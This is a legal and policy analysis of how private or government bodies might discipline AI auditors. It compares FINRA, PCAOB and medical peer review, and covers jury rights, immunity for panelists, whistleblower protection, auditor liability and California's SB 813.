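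When FINRA's staff finish an investigation, they can drop the case, send a private letter of caution, negotiate a settlement, or file a complaint. Settlements resolved more than 90 percent of FINRA's enforcement actions, according to an analysis of 2015 cases that Ryan cites. Someone who fights the charges files a written answer and may then inspect the documents that the staff gathered, except privileged and some internal ones. The accused has fewer ways to get evidence from the other side than a defendant in an ordinary lawsuit.

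At FINRA, a panel of three hears the witnesses and decides by majority vote. One member is a FINRA hearing officer, and the other two are usually volunteers from the securities industry. Finding volunteers who don't compete with the accused would be much harder for an AI body than for FINRA, whose industry has more than 600,000 registered people. At the PCAOB, a hearing officer on the board's staff decides alone.

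The loser can appeal within the organization. At FINRA, appeals go to the National Adjudicatory Council, made up of volunteers from inside and outside the industry, and at the PCAOB they go to the five board members. A sanctioned person can then appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and after that to a federal appeals court. The court must accept the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, so the facts are largely settled before the case reaches court.

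Whether the auditor can keep working during an appeal depends on the stage and the sanction. FINRA's penalties generally don't take effect during an appeal to the Council. On appeal to the SEC, fines and suspensions remain on hold, but a bar or expulsion normally takes effect at once, which a firm called Alpine Securities challenged in court. PCAOB sanctions stay on hold during SEC review unless the SEC orders otherwise. For AI, a fixed rule either way seems unwise. A stay that the reviewer can lift, as in PCAOB cases, would protect an auditor with a good defense and still allow quick action against one who had invented results.

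According to Ryan, only nine of the PCAOB's several hundred cases in its first two decades reached the SEC, and only two reached a court. In one of those, *Laccetti v. SEC* (2018), the court set aside the sanctions more than nine years after the case began. PCAOB investigators had let Laccetti, a partner at Ernst & Young, bring a lawyer to his interview but not an accounting expert to help the lawyer. The court held that this infringed his right to counsel. An AI auditor's lawyer would need such help even more, because few lawyers could tell whether an investigator's question about a model evaluation was fair.

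An evaluator with 20 employees can't spend nine years on an appeal. It would probably settle even if it had a reasonable defense, so nobody would write a decision explaining to other auditors what competent work requires.

### Do fines require a jury?

An auditor facing a fine from a federal body may be entitled to a jury trial as well as a fair hearing. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "suits at common law", roughly the claims that English courts of law once heard. The SEC had used its in-house procedure to fine an investment adviser, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury. It reasoned that only courts of law could impose a fine meant to punish, and that securities fraud closely resembles the old claim of fraud.

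The Court kept an exception for cases about "public rights", which Congress may let an agency decide without a jury. The exception can cover detailed technical rules that have no equivalent in older law. Its limits are unclear, and appeals courts have since interpreted them differently, as Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes. Appeals courts have let agencies fine companies without a jury for breaking rules on shipping flammable paint by air and on running nursing homes. But one court required a jury when the Department of Labor fined a farm for failing to give workers promised housing and kitchen access, because the case resembled a suit for breach of contract. The Supreme Court has agreed to review that decision.

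These cases suggest that an AI auditor's right to a jury depends on the charge. A fine for hiding shares in a developer resembles a fine for fraud, so a federal agency would probably need a jury trial to impose it. A fine for failing to keep documents in a required form is more like enforcing a building code, so it may not require a jury. Fines for careless testing are the hardest to predict, because a new licensing law might create the duty but the claim would resemble malpractice. Some courts instead ask whether the government has historically controlled the subject without juries. Two of them upheld fines on bank officials partly for that reason, but AI auditing has no such history.

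#### Making fines and bans hold up

The Supreme Court approved one way around the problem in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million over its treatment of customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the procedure, eight to one, because the order was not binding. If AT&T refused to pay, the government would have to win a fresh jury trial before collecting anything.

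Congress could write a similar rule for AI auditors. The Court upheld the order partly because of a ban on using an unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings. Copying that ban would weaken a useful threat, because the agency could not refuse to renew an auditor's license over an unpaid fine until a court had ordered payment.

Suspensions and bars are legally safer than fines. In January 2026 a federal judge held in *Sztrom v. SEC* that *Jarkesy* does not stop the SEC from imposing them in its own proceedings, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). An Under Secretary who revoked an IVO's license under the FRONTIER Act could rely on the same reasoning. But the question isn't settled, because in March the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Jarkesy* to an order that restricted a company's advertising without fining it.

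#### FINRA, the PCAOB and the states

Ryan argues that *Jarkesy* should also cover FINRA and the PCAOB, since both impose fines and many of their charges resemble fraud, negligence or malpractice. The argument is stronger against the PCAOB, because it counts as part of the government. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asks a court to stop the board's cases against two accountants. King & Spalding's *PCAOB and Anonymous Accounting Firm Stipulate to Dismissal of Case* (2025) reports that an anonymous accounting firm dropped a similar challenge after settling with the PCAOB. By early October 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether the PCAOB's fines require a jury trial.

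FINRA has done better in court so far. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected on procedural grounds a claim to a jury trial by Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred and ordered to pay $130,000 in restitution (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial*, 2026). In April a district judge in Washington said that private membership organizations don't have to hold jury trials before they fine members. She also ruled that the claim before her belonged in an appeals court, so her remark may carry little weight in that court.

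Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out that the Seventh Amendment's jury guarantee does not apply to the states. A state legislature could therefore let its own board fine AI auditors without a jury trial, though it would have to check whether the state's constitution requires one.

### The European approach

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when a person's civil rights are at stake. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v. Belgium* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 6 to a professional body that had suspended doctors from practice. The disciplinary body need not meet every requirement itself if the accused can appeal to a court that can reexamine the facts and the law. An appeal may not be enough if it is limited to points of law or if the court simply accepts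 the body's findings.

The contrast with FINRA is clearest in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). The speed skater Claudia Pechstein challenged a two-year doping ban before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal whose authority she had to accept in order to compete professionally. Because she had no real choice, the European court held that Article 6 applied and that she should have had the public hearing she requested. American brokers also have little choice about joining FINRA, but American courts first ask whether the body belongs to the government.

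If a British or EU law required AI auditors to belong to a private body, that body would probably have to meet the fair-hearing requirements in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights or let auditors appeal to a court that does. The convention might not protect an auditor expelled from a voluntary association.

### An auditor who missed a dangerous capability

Suppose an audit firm reports in March that a new model gives amateurs little help with growing a dangerous virus. Two of its scientists spent eight days testing a single copy of the model with ordinary research tools. In July, a university researcher has 200 copies of the model work together for a week, and they correct the mistakes that would have stopped an amateur. Someone files a complaint, and the firm replies that its test was reasonable in March, when hardly any auditors used large groups of copies in biology tests.

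If the standard in force in March required tests with many copies, the case is easy. More likely, it required something like "methods appropriate to the risk", in which case the panel must work out what that meant in practice.

Other auditors' reports from that spring would help, as would research published before the test, but the firm's planning notes might matter most. The firm has a good defense if the notes show that it considered using many copies, asked the developer for the computing power, and was refused, but not if they show that a scientist suggested the method and a manager replied that the client wouldn't like it.

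#### When the experts disagree

The prosecution's expert might testify that any serious evaluator would have tried many copies by March, while the firm's expert calls the method experimental. In such disputes, English medical law applies *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if others would not. Since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a court can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis.

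A disciplinary panel could adapt this rule, but in AI auditing the "responsible body" might be a dozen people at two firms who trained together. The panel should therefore give more weight to their reasons than to how many of them agree. For instance, the firm's expert might show that groups of copies had performed no better than single copies on the biology tests available in March.

Panelists will also find it hard to set aside what happened in July. In Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), anesthesiologists reviewing case histories were less likely to call the same care appropriate if the patient's injury was permanent than if it was temporary. A panel judging an AI auditor could reduce this bias by asking outside specialists to assess the March test plan, mixed in with several others, before they learn the July result. But the field is so small that many of them might already know it.

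#### How sure must the panel be?

FINRA and the PCAOB need only prove that a violation more likely than not occurred. California courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard, before a board revokes the license of a doctor or another professional whose license requires long training and exams. The courts have accepted the lower standard for occupational licenses that are easier to get, such as those for auto repair. AI auditors take no exam to join California's registry, so a court might apply the lower standard to a specialist evaluator, while the accountancy board would have to meet the higher one against an accountant accused of the same fault.

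The standard of proof could decide the March case, because if the panel found the prosecution's expert only slightly more convincing, the firm would lose under the lower standard and win under the higher one. It would make sense to let panels order compulsory training under the lower standard but require clear and convincing evidence to remove an auditor for incompetence, at least while the field disagrees so much about its methods.

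The panel may be able to avoid the scientific dispute by comparing what the firm tested with what it claimed. If the firm reported that "one copy, tested for eight days, gave little help", its claim was true. But if it reported that the model "cannot materially help an amateur", it went well beyond the evidence, and the panel could reach that finding without deciding whether anyone should have tried 200 copies.

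#### Evidence too dangerous to show

The panel has to see some of what the model produced, but the full July transcript might help someone grow the virus. The firm's scientists routinely handle such material, so showing it to them adds little risk. The greater danger is copies held by lawyers, panelists and clerks. They could read the transcript in a secure room, or use a version that omits the crucial steps and has been checked for fairness by an independent biologist.

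The panel should not rely on evidence that nobody on the accused's side may see. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), which concerned an engineer who had lost his security clearance, the Supreme Court stressed that people in his position must normally have a chance to disprove the evidence against them.

The developer's trade secrets could be just as important to the defense. The audit firm may want to prove that the developer refused it computing power or hid an internal test with a worse result, but the firm's contract may forbid it to disclose what it knows, and it may have no notes. Both sides should therefore be able to use any power to get the developer's documents, with limits on who could read them. The developer would also have to preserve the March version of the model, or nobody could repeat the test.

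#### Should the hearing be public?

FINRA publishes its complaints and decisions whatever the outcome, while the PCAOB's cases generally stay secret unless they end in a sanction. Secrecy protects an auditor who may be innocent, but an auditor who challenges the process in court can have to reveal that they are accused. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let an accountant sue the PCAOB under a pseudonym. The court held that the law protects the documents and hearings in a PCAOB case but not the identity of the accused, according to King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge* (2026).

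European law offers a compromise between public and private hearings. In *Diennet v. France* (1995), a disciplinary body had heard a doctor's case in private to protect patients' confidences. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, because the case was about his practice of giving consultations by post and nothing suggested that patients' details would come up. If they had come up, the body could have closed the hearing at that point. A panel on AI auditors could likewise close the hearing while it discusses the July transcript and hold the rest in public.

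The body should probably make a case public when it files charges rather than when it receives a complaint. A small evaluator could lose its clients over an accusation that an investigator would have dismissed in a week. Once there is enough evidence for a charge, clients relying on the firm's other reports have good reason to know. The panel should publish its reasons even if it clears the firm, because other auditors need to know whether testing a single copy was good enough in March and whether it still is.

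## Who is protected from lawsuits over discipline and audits?

A disciplinary case can lead to lawsuits against nearly everyone involved. Suppose a former employee reports that an audit firm approved a developer's safeguards after hardly testing them, and a professional body expels the firm as a result. A criminal later gets past those safeguards and uses the developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The firm might sue the panel members for destroying its business and the former employee for defamation. The patient's family might sue the developer and the audit firm.

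Different defendants need different protections. Immunity stops people from suing a disciplinary body or its panel members over their decisions. Legal privileges and whistleblower laws protect people who report misconduct or testify about it. A safe harbor protects a developer because an auditor has approved its work. The audit firm has no special protection, but ordinary negligence law often favors it. These protections are easy to confuse, but a good reason for protecting unpaid panelists doesn't justify protecting developers.

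### Government panels

In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), a commodities dealer sued officials of the Department of Agriculture for $32 million after they tried and failed to take away his company's registration. The U.S. Supreme Court held that most federal officials have only qualified immunity. They don't have to pay for honest mistakes of judgment but may have to pay if they violated a constitutional rule they knew or should have known.

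The Court gave absolute immunity to the people who preside over agency hearings, the officials who decide to start or continue a case, and the lawyers who present the evidence. This immunity protects them even if they act out of malice. The Court reasoned that people who lose such cases often accuse the official of bad motives and sue in retaliation, and that officials who feared such suits might not decide honestly. The accused also has less need to sue for damages when the hearing has its own safeguards, such as an independent hearing officer, a chance to challenge the evidence, a written record and an appeal.

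A panel without those safeguards gets less protection. In *Cleavinger v. Saxner* (1985), a committee of three prison officials had punished two inmates for encouraging a work stoppage. The inmates sued, and a jury awarded them $4,500 each, though appeals within the prison system had by then cleared their records. The Supreme Court held that the officials had only qualified immunity because they answered to the warden and worked alongside the employee who had brought the charge, and because the inmates could not have a lawyer or cross-examine witnesses.

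A fair hearing therefore protects the accused and also helps shield the panel from lawsuits. Members of a government panel that disciplines AI auditors would probably have absolute immunity if a retired judge presided, the accused could question witnesses, and the decision could be appealed. Three government evaluators who relied on an investigator's summary and reported to the investigator's boss might not have that immunity.

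Even qualified immunity may now be hard to overcome in federal cases. *Unqualified Immunity and the Betrayal of Butz v. Economou* argues that federal officials have absolute immunity in practice, because courts now allow constitutional claims for damages against them in very few contexts. The paper comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that often sues the government. If the FRONTIER Act passed and an official revoked an auditor's license out of spite, the auditor might get the license back but no compensation.

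California's registry would probably work much the same way. Under state law, a public employee is not liable for bringing an administrative case, even maliciously and without good grounds, and an agency is generally not liable for discretionary decisions to grant or revoke a license. The auditor could still bring a federal civil rights claim against individual officials, subject to the immunities in *Butz* and *Cleavinger*. The rule on licensing decisions would also make it hard for the patient's family to sue the state for leaving a careless auditor on its list.

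### Private bodies with public powers

Courts have extended absolute immunity to stock exchanges and to FINRA when they act as regulators. Philip Barbara, a former floor clerk, sued the New York Stock Exchange after it barred him from its trading floor for misconduct. In *Barbara v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1996), Judge Mahoney held for the Second Circuit that nobody could sue the exchange for damages over its disciplinary proceedings. Barbara also had to use up his administrative appeals before asking a court for an injunction.

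The protection extends to an exchange's employees, who have the same immunity as comparable SEC employees when they carry out regulatory duties Congress has delegated, according to Judge Rakoff's *Opinion and Order*. A later appellate ruling published by the New York Courts also protected Nasdaq's parent company and its officers. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), the Second Circuit refused to make an exception even for fraud.

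The immunity does not apply when the body acts as an ordinary business. Steven Weissman bought shares in WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, and said he had relied on Nasdaq's advertisements for the stock. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit let him sue because promoting a stock was commercial conduct that Congress had not delegated to Nasdaq. The Second Circuit later denied immunity to exchanges accused of selling unfair advantages to high-speed traders. Flumenbaum and Karp describe this as a departure from the court's earlier approach in *Court Declines to Extend Absolute Immunity In Claims Against Stock Exchanges*.

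A law review article, *Immunocompromised* (2014), would go further and deny immunity whenever business concerns were an exchange's main motive. This would matter for an AI body that both disciplined auditors and tested models itself, as SAFA's founders have considered doing. If such a body had statutory powers and suspended a competing evaluator, *Barbara* would probably protect it, since suspending people is what regulators do. Under the article's test, immunity would depend on whether the body's main motive was to win the competitor's clients. Under either approach, the body could be sued over an advertisement that called its members' audits reliable.

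Legislatures can also write immunity into a body's founding law. Sarbanes-Oxley gives PCAOB employees who carry out investigations the same immunity as federal employees in similar circumstances. In Britain, a 2004 act protects the Financial Reporting Council and its staff from damages over their regulatory work, and the Companies Act gives the recognized accountants' bodies similar protection. The 2004 protection lasts for 12 months after the government pays a grant. Both British protections exclude acts in bad faith and breaches of human rights law.

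The exception for bad faith would suit AI auditing better than the American rule. The field is so small that panelists may compete with the accused, and a panelist who knowingly ruins an innocent rival should not have complete protection. But almost anyone who loses a case can allege bad faith, so courts would need to dismiss allegations unsupported by evidence.

### The bargain offered to doctors

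A purely voluntary body has no delegated powers, so it probably could not claim an exchange's immunity. Private reviewers in American medicine have a different protection, a law that shields them from damages if they investigate properly and treat the accused fairly.

The case of Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, shows why doctors wanted protection and why they might abuse it. Patrick turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then played leading roles in a review of his competence at the town's only hospital. He resigned before it finished and sued them under antitrust law. A jury awarded him $650,000, which the law tripled. Many doctors feared that serving on a review committee could bankrupt them.

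Congress responded with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 while the case was still in the courts. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled for Patrick because state officials had not supervised the review. The new act came too late to protect the doctors he had sued.

The act protects hospitals, medical societies and individual reviewers from damages under most federal and state laws, including antitrust law. It applies if:

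- the reviewers reasonably believed that their action would further good health care
- they made a reasonable effort to find out the facts
- the doctor had adequate notice and a fair hearing
- they reasonably believed that the facts justified the action

Courts presume that the reviewers met all four conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. Under the act, a hearing always qualifies if the doctor gets at least 30 days' notice, may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and receives written reasons, and if nobody on the panel is in direct economic competition with the doctor. Reviewers may suspend a doctor first and hold the hearing later if patients are in imminent danger.

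In return, hospitals must report serious sanctions to a national database, which other hospitals must check before they let a doctor practice. A hospital that fails to report can lose its protection for three years. The act does not prevent civil rights claims, government antitrust suits or injunctions. A doctor who loses a frivolous lawsuit may have to pay the reviewers' legal costs.

#### A shield for dishonest reviews?

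Critics argue that the act lets doctors use "sham" reviews to get rid of rivals or whistleblowers. Courts ask whether a reasonable reviewer could have believed that the action against the doctor would improve care. If so, the actual reviewers' motives don't matter, even if they wanted to take the doctor's patients.

The Fifth Circuit applied this rule in *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008). A Dallas hospital had restricted the work of Lawrence Poliner, a cardiologist, while colleagues reviewed his cases, and he claimed that competitors were responsible. A jury awarded him more than $360 million, which the trial judge greatly reduced. The appeals court threw out the rest because the hospital had met the act's conditions and the reviewers' alleged bad faith was irrelevant.

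Supporters of the rule point out that a disciplined doctor can almost always find a reviewer who disliked or competed with him, so if motives mattered, many reviews would end in a long trial. Even now, courts have generally treated the act as protection from paying damages rather than from being sued, so innocent reviewers can spend years in litigation before they win.

California's Civil Code section 43.7 is consistent with the critics' position on motives. It protects professional societies and their committee members from damages if the members acted without malice, made a reasonable effort to get the facts, and reasonably believed that those facts justified the action. It lists accounting and engineering societies, among many others, but not associations of AI auditors.

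An AI association might argue that it is an engineering society. It would also have to show that its members include at least 25 percent of the eligible practitioners in its area, or a majority if it has fewer than 100 members. That would be difficult because there is not yet an agreed definition of an AI auditor.

#### Would the bargain suit an AI body?

Panelists seem to need some protection from lawsuits. A university virologist has little reason to spend a week judging an audit firm if the firm can then sue her for its lost income. A developer that likes a lenient auditor could pay for that auditor's lawsuit. Under the medical bargain, a voluntary body would also have a practical reason to hold fair hearings, because its panelists would lose their protection if a hearing was careless.

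The test of reasonable belief is the weak point in this legal protection. It works well when an auditor is accused of reporting tests it never ran. But when specialists disagree about how to test a model, a panel could reasonably believe almost anything about whether a test was competent, so the law might protect nearly every decision against an unpopular auditor. Panels that review doctors usually have medical records and more settled standards to work from.

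The duty to find out the facts would also require less of a voluntary AI body than of a hospital. A hospital holds its own records, but the AI body would have to ask the developer for records. If the developer refused, the body could claim it had made a reasonable effort even though it had seen hardly any evidence.

A law for AI should therefore give less protection than the 1986 act. It could protect panels that punish dishonesty, but protect panels that punish incompetence only if they applied a written standard in force at the time of the audit. It could exclude panelists who compete with the accused or work for a developer the accused has audited, and remove the protection from anyone who acted with malice, as California does. Congress would have to pass the law for it to cover federal antitrust claims, which a state cannot block.

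Until then, a voluntary body can buy insurance for its panelists and ask new members to waive some of their rights to sue. State law can limit these waivers. California, for instance, does not enforce contracts that excuse people from responsibility for their own fraud or deliberate injury.

### People who report auditors

The former employee in the example needs protection too. AB 1405 bars employers from retaliating, but she has already left and now fears a lawsuit claiming that she lied.

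A complainant's protection depends largely on where she complained. If she complained to a government agency to prompt an official investigation, California law generally gives her absolute protection from defamation claims. If she complained to a private association instead, she would probably have only the weaker privilege for statements to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, which she would lose if she acted with malice.

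California also lets defendants ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit over protected speech early and make the plaintiff pay their legal fees. In *Kibler v. Northern Inyo County Local Hospital District* (2006), the state Supreme Court applied this law to a hospital's review of a doctor, partly because state law required hospitals to conduct such reviews. A voluntary AI body could not argue that the law required its reviews, and people who complained to it might have to show that they were speaking about a public issue.

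The law also favors government agencies as recipients of confidential evidence. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law, but it does not list private professional bodies as recipients. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect a developer's engineer who told a state agency that an auditor had broken AB 1405, but not if she told only an association. A voluntary body should warn people about this before they send it a developer's documents.

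The medical act protects anyone who gives reviewers information about a doctor, unless the person knows the information is false. A similar rule for AI auditors would encourage their colleagues to report honest suspicions without protecting people who knowingly make false reports. It should also cover developers' staff and rival auditors, who may be the only outsiders able to recognize a bad test.

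Expert witnesses should still be open to professional discipline over their testimony, even though nobody can sue them for it. In *General Medical Council v. Meadow* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a doctor's immunity from suit over his evidence at a murder trial did not stop his regulator from disciplining him for it. An AI specialist who lied to a panel about accepted testing methods should also risk losing her own credential.

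### What the auditor owes its client and the public

A developer can sue its auditor for breach of contract or careless work, though the contract may limit how much it can recover. This does little to prevent lenient audits, since a developer is unlikely to sue over a favorable report it wanted. Other people have more reason to sue, but many of them can't.

The traditional American rule for accountants comes from *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). A lender had relied on an audit of a rubber importer that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the lender could sue the auditors for fraud but not for negligence, because one careless mistake could otherwise make them liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

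In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that generally only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Others can sue over a careless false statement only if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990) set similar limits in Britain. If these rules apply to AI auditors, an insurer might have a claim when the auditor knew the insurer would use the report to decide whether to cover the developer. A hospital that bought the model after reading a summary online probably wouldn't have one, at least for its financial losses.

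Courts are more willing to hold inspectors liable for injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found negligence by TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified a French manufacturer of defective breast implants.

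The patient's family would have a harder case than the woman with the shoes, because the patient never relied on the audit. They would have to convince a court that the auditor owed a duty to strangers, that a careful test would have found the weakness, and that the developer would then have fixed it. The auditor could also cite the criminal's role as a defense. No court appears to have decided whether a frontier AI auditor owes such a duty.

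Business groups have asked for auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Such liability is reasonable in principle, but the damages from one catastrophe could exceed a specialist evaluator's total assets, which would discourage it from testing the most dangerous systems.

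Germany caps the liability of accountants who audit listed companies at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for intentional or grossly negligent conduct. A law for AI auditors could set a lower cap and require insurance up to that amount. Victims of a careless audit could then collect from insurers, who would have a reason to check auditors' work before covering them.

### California's shrinking safe harbor

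SB 813 began as a bill to protect developers. Under its March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have been a complete defense in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

The defense would have protected more than developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the certified self-driving software it uses but sends its cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the software's developer. The wording was so broad that a careless certifier might also have used its own certificate as a defense.

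Supporters saw the bill as a way to get developers to accept oversight without a fixed set of rules. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that technology changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date while answering to the government. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

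The committee's staff doubted that the bill would make AI safer. A certified developer would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers, and a business using the model would be better off not knowing about them. Certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to win them. Consumer, technology and children's groups that opposed the bill added that the defense would still apply while the Attorney General was removing a bad certifier.

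The most useful objection came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, which argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards when they decide whether it took reasonable care. A developer that had met a demanding standard would therefore have a good argument without the bill, and the bill would also have protected developers that had met only a weak standard.

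#### From a defense to a presumption

The bill's author agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption protected only developers, and an injured person could overcome it with evidence that the court found contrary to it.

This benefit was much smaller than it sounds, because a person who sues for negligence must already prove that the defendant was careless. Once the patient's family had an expert who could testify that the safeguards were poor, the presumption would probably have helped the developer little. It also would not have protected the developer against claims that don't depend on carelessness, such as some product defect claims.

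The California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the presumption version to create extra work for the state's Department of Justice and possibly for the courts (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

By January 2026, a Senate summary of the bill no longer listed any protection from lawsuits. Fathom still supported the bill, arguing that certifiers could keep adapting their standards to new risks. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The objection was fair for a voluntary scheme, because developers have less reason to pay for an audit that brings no legal benefit.

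#### Relevant but not conclusive

In July 2026, the Assembly committee amended the bill to add the compromise that became law. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under one of the act's recognized standards is relevant but does not decide the case. Failing to follow one of these standards does not by itself make anyone liable. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the final bill passed the Assembly by 67 to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0.

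The developer in the hospital case could therefore show the jury its audit, if the audit had followed a recognized standard. The family could reply that the auditor had hardly tested the safeguards, and might be able to cite the body's findings against the audit firm as evidence. Under the original bill, if the certificate was still in force when the patient died, the family would have lost unless they proved intentional misconduct.

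An audit could also help the family. If the auditor had warned that the safeguards were weak and the developer released the model anyway, the report would be strong evidence of carelessness. Some developers might then ask auditors to give serious warnings by phone, so a disciplinary body should require auditors to put them in writing.

The new rule gives developers a modest reason to choose a respected auditor, because a jury is more likely to believe one with a clean record. It does not protect the auditor, since it covers lawsuits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI, and an auditor who only examines a model does none of these.

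## To whom must a private disciplinary body answer?

When the law protects a disciplinary body and its panelists from lawsuits, an auditor they treat badly can rarely win damages. Someone else must therefore be able to overrule the body, replace its directors or control its money. American law requires some of this supervision. Under a constitutional rule called private nondelegation, a private body may use government power only if a government agency controls it. The rule does not apply to a body without government power, but antitrust law limits how far its members can shut others out of a market.

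### Two laws about coal

In the 1930s Congress twice enlisted coal companies to regulate their own industry. Under the first law, the producers of most of the country's coal could agree with miners' representatives on hours and wages, and the agreement bound companies that had never signed it. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) because Congress had given some businesses power over others whose interests often conflicted with theirs.

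The second law let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the commission made the decisions and the producers only helped.

The Court reaffirmed this distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to manage a fund for affordable phone and internet service. The company prepares forecasts that the FCC uses to calculate how much carriers must pay into the fund. The Court allowed this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and can revise every forecast before it takes effect.

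A professional body that only drafted standards for AI auditors would fit easily within these cases, provided that an agency could rewrite the drafts. Discipline is harder to fit because the body could demand an auditor's emails, charge the auditor and suspend it before any official looked at the case, and most of the damage would be done by then.

### Expelling a member before anyone reviews it

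FINRA ordered Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, to change how it handled its customers' money. It later accused the firm of ignoring the order and began a fast-track case to expel it. Alpine asked the courts to stop the case, arguing that a private company was enforcing federal law without government control. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could continue the case but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out.

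Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, explains that the court treated immediate expulsion differently from other sanctions because the firm would have to close its securities business, which a later win at the SEC could not undo. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) points out that the ruling covers only fast-track expulsions of firms, and that the court did not question any sanction that FINRA enforces after the SEC has affirmed it. The ruling was also preliminary, based on what Alpine would probably be able to prove. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

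One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped FINRA's activities wholesale. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, he and his colleagues disagreed mainly about how much supervision the Constitution requires. The other two judges thought a fresh SEC review at the end of a case was usually enough.

If Congress gave an AI body the power to bar auditors, the body should not expel an auditor until a government agency has had a chance to review the decision. The delay is awkward in an emergency, such as when an auditor has leaked an unreleased model. Congress could let the agency order an immediate suspension at the body's request, so that an official would see the evidence before the auditor had to stop work. The body might be able to suspend auditors on its own under *Alpine*, but a small auditor could argue that a suspension would put it out of business just as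 expulsion would.

### Who polices horse racing?

The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has taken a stricter view in a long dispute over horse racing regulation. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing. The Authority writes the rules under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversight. The Authority and its contractors can also search stables, issue subpoenas, and fine, suspend or sue people.

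In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's power to make rules was unconstitutional, because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy. Congress soon let the FTC cancel, change or add to the rules, as the SEC can do with FINRA's. All three appeals courts that have considered the question agree that this change solved the rulemaking problem, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

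The appeals courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. SCOTUSblog's *Oklahoma v. United States* records that on June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Court did the same with the parallel cases. The Sixth Circuit again upheld the enforcement powers in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again struck them down on June 11, 2026. The Eighth Circuit had upheld them in 2024 but had not ruled again by July 2026.

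#### Why review at the end was not enough

In the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Kyle Duncan found nothing in the act that let the FTC approve or stop investigations, searches, charges or lawsuits. The FTC can reconsider a penalty from scratch, but only after the Authority has investigated, charged and punished someone, and the penalty usually stays in force during the appeal. Duncan compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. He reasoned that the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the mayor could later cancel a fine.

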